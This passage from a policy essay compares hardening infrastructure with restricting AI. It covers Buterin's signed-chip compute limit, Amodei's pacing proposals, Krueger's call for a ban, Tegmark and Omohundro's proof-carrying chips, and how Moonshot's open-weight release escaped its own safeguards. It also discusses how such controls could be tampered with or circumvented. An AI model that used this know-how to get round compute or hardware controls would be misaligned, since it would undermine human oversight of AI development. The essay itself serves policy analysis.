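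Buterin is more hopeful, because some defences work against many viruses. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 that ends after two months, thanks to clean indoor air, personal air testers, and masks. If each infected person would normally infect three others, and cleaner air halved that to 1.5, then masks and staying at home could cut it by another 40%, to 0.9, and the outbreak would shrink. An air filter can remove a virus without recognising it, so, like a proof, it can protect against threats nobody has thought of.

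But filters are far less reliable than a proof, and owners would have to install them in millions of buildings. They also do little against a disease that spreads through food or insects. Biology might eventually favour defenders, but the theory about software flaws is no reason to assume it will.

### Could society survive the remaining harm?

The fourth premise is easiest to believe about thefts, frauds and local blackouts. Society already copes with many of these, and good design can limit them. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) notes that defenders can slow things down by requiring human approval for risky actions, limiting the speed of transfers or locking accounts. A bank that delays large transfers for a day may recover money that an agent could otherwise have moved abroad in seconds.

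Extra layers of defence can also compensate for large numbers of attackers. If each layer independently stops 90% of the attacks that reach it, one more layer cancels out a tenfold increase in attacks. But the same work finds that the chance of a breach is more sensitive to how fast defenders detect attacks relative to how fast attackers get through. An agent that completes its attack before anyone notices could therefore make several of these layers much less useful.

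Rare disasters are harder to dismiss. Suppose 10,000 groups have access to unrestricted agents, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 1% per year, or about 26% over 30 years. Recovering on average is little comfort if the catastrophe is a pandemic that kills a large share of humanity. Nobody knows the real figures, but anyone who defends the fourth premise has to argue that they are very small.

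Restrictions and hardening reduce this risk in different ways. For each route i to catastrophe, let nᵢ be the number of attempts per year and pᵢ the chance that an attempt succeeds. When the risks are small, the yearly total is roughly:

n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + n₃p₃ + …

Hardening lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds (pᵢ) on the routes it covers, perhaps to zero. Restrictions can lower the number of attempts (nᵢ) on many routes at once, though rarely to zero. Suppose cyberattacks and all other routes each contribute a 1% yearly risk. Perfect hardening against cyberattacks would cut the total from 2% to 1%, and restrictions that prevented half of all attempts would do the same. Doing both would cut it to 0.5%.

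This calculation leaves out the downsides of restrictions, which Buterin and Peterson's group consider large. But securing the power grid alone would not be enough to avoid those downsides, because the risk from the other routes would remain.

### Substitute, delay or ban?

The best argument for hardening infrastructure as a substitute for restrictions is that restrictions may never arrive, or may not cover the most dangerous users. *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White, September 2026) reported that major developers supported slowing down while policymakers struggled to agree. By December, Dario Amodei's latest proposals for US legislation had been poorly received outside his company, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). ARIA had already begun hardening without waiting for an international agreement.

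Even a successful law might have a large gap. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely cause of a disaster involving superintelligence, and he expects governments to exempt their own militaries from safety rules. A verified gateway, however, works the same way against a foreign army's agent as against a criminal's.

This is a strong argument for starting to harden now, but it doesn't show that hardening would be enough. A town that can't stop its neighbours from lighting fires should fireproof its own houses, but it would still be safer if the neighbours stopped.

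In *d/acc*, Buterin prefers liability rules, but if he became convinced the world needed something stronger, he would want the ability to cut worldwide available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical time. The delay would give people time to develop defensive technology, and he thinks a year of urgent preparation could be worth a century of complacent work. He describes both measures as temporary stopgaps, because what requires a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

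*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the head of Anthropic, argues for slowing AI development without stopping it. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. He proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier of development. He also expects well-directed AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse, which fits well with hardening infrastructure.

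The proposed speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Ninety days is a useful amount of time for writing proofs, since AI agents verified their Signal program in four weeks, but it is very little for a utility that replaces its controllers every 15 years. Amodei's plan would therefore help defenders much more if operators could already install verified software quickly.

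Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Amodei is wrong, a short delay may not be nearly enough.

Krueger rejects this optimism. He expects AI to surpass human intelligence in all areas in roughly five years unless something changes, and thinks human extinction or complete disempowerment could be more likely than not. He therefore wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI. He says other measures may reduce the risk, but not to an acceptable level, and that resilience efforts are meaningless if humanity goes extinct.

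His conclusion depends heavily on his estimate of the danger, which his short essay states without much argument. But someone who thinks the risk is far lower can still accept part of his reasoning. Someone has to be alive to repair a power grid after an attack, so preventing extinction should take priority over protecting against smaller disasters. Hardening still has some value, because some of the same defences might help prevent extinction, and a ban might fail.

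Tegmark and Omohundro want to apply proofs to the AI as well as to the systems it might attack. They propose chips that would run only programs with a proof of safety. They would first secure nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then the chips that run AGIs and the factories that make those chips. Control over the chips could also slow the development of frontier AI.

Tegmark and Omohundro's system would provide several chances to stop the virus plot. The AI would not design the virus, the DNA machine would not make it, and the drones would not fly. Each safeguard depends on somebody specifying what "safe" means, which is hardest for the virus. Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that powerful programs with such proofs will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings seem too messy to verify. A strict version of their rule would therefore exclude today's leading models, which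 makes it closer to Krueger's ban than to the hardening proposal.

### Restrictions leak too

Advocates of hardening can point out that restrictions on AI also fail. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot was worried about misuse, so it removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it announced in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. That was still well above its predecessor's score of 33%.

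Moonshot deserves credit for describing frankly how it measured and reduced its model's ability to write working exploits, which Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, considers unusual for a company. The model failed about twice as many of the test's tasks as it would have without the reduction. But it was still far better at hacking than the model it replaced, probably because much of what makes a model good at ordinary programming also makes it good at hacking.

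In early November, Moonshot published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) explains that anyone can now run the model independently. Moonshot can't take back the copies, watch what people do with them or stop anyone from training the missing material back in. If governments decide next year that the model is too dangerous, they can no longer solve the problem by regulating Moonshot.

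This is a serious problem for any plan that relies only on safeguards inside models, but a smaller one for limits on computing power. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses the same base as its predecessor, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, nearly ninety times as much as a laptop with 16 gigabytes. Running many copies at full speed still requires specialised hardware, at least until hardware improves or a much smaller model matches its capability.

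An imperfect restriction can also give defenders useful time. If an open model catches up with a closed one six months later, defenders have had six months to use the closed model to find flaws and write proofs. Hardening is also incomplete, because some code is unproved, some systems are carelessly configured and some operators never install the hardened software. It usually makes sense to use two imperfect defences together, as long as their drawbacks are acceptable.

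### Using proofs to enforce limits

Most restrictions on AI rely on computers to enforce them. A licence for a powerful model is much less useful if a thief can copy the model from the developer's servers. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore list security against hackers who want to steal or exploit AI systems among the first uses of formal proof. A verified login service or a verified compartment for AI agents could protect both AI laboratories and waterworks.

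Buterin's emergency limit on computing power would need similar tools. He suggests putting a trusted chip in industrial AI hardware, but not in consumer devices. Each week, the hardware would keep running only if it received signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them not connected to a military. Its specification might be:

A device runs AI programs in a given week only if it has received a valid signature for that week from each of the three bodies.

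This is about as simple as the specification for the pump's gateway, and engineers could use the same kinds of verified code to check signatures and isolate the checker from everything else. The week number prevents an owner from reusing an old signature, just as the serial number prevents an attacker from replaying an old command to the pump.

The signature deliberately doesn't name the device, so a signature for one device works for all of them. This prevents the three bodies from secretly keeping a favoured company or army running while everyone else stops. The same omission would be dangerous in a command to a water valve. For people who support hardening because they distrust whoever would enforce restrictions, this design improves on an ordinary licensing system, though the three bodies would still have a great deal of power.

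Physical tampering is the main technical weakness. Like the owner of a benchtop DNA synthesiser, the owner of a data centre has physical access to the hardware and may have years to work on it. A proof about the chip's design doesn't show that the factory followed it or that nobody has modified the chip since. Buterin would add random inspections, and his plan can tolerate some cheating because it aims to remove only 90–99% of computing power. But if a government hid enough unmodified chips to train a dangerous model, the other countries would have slowed their own AI development without stopping the project they feared most.
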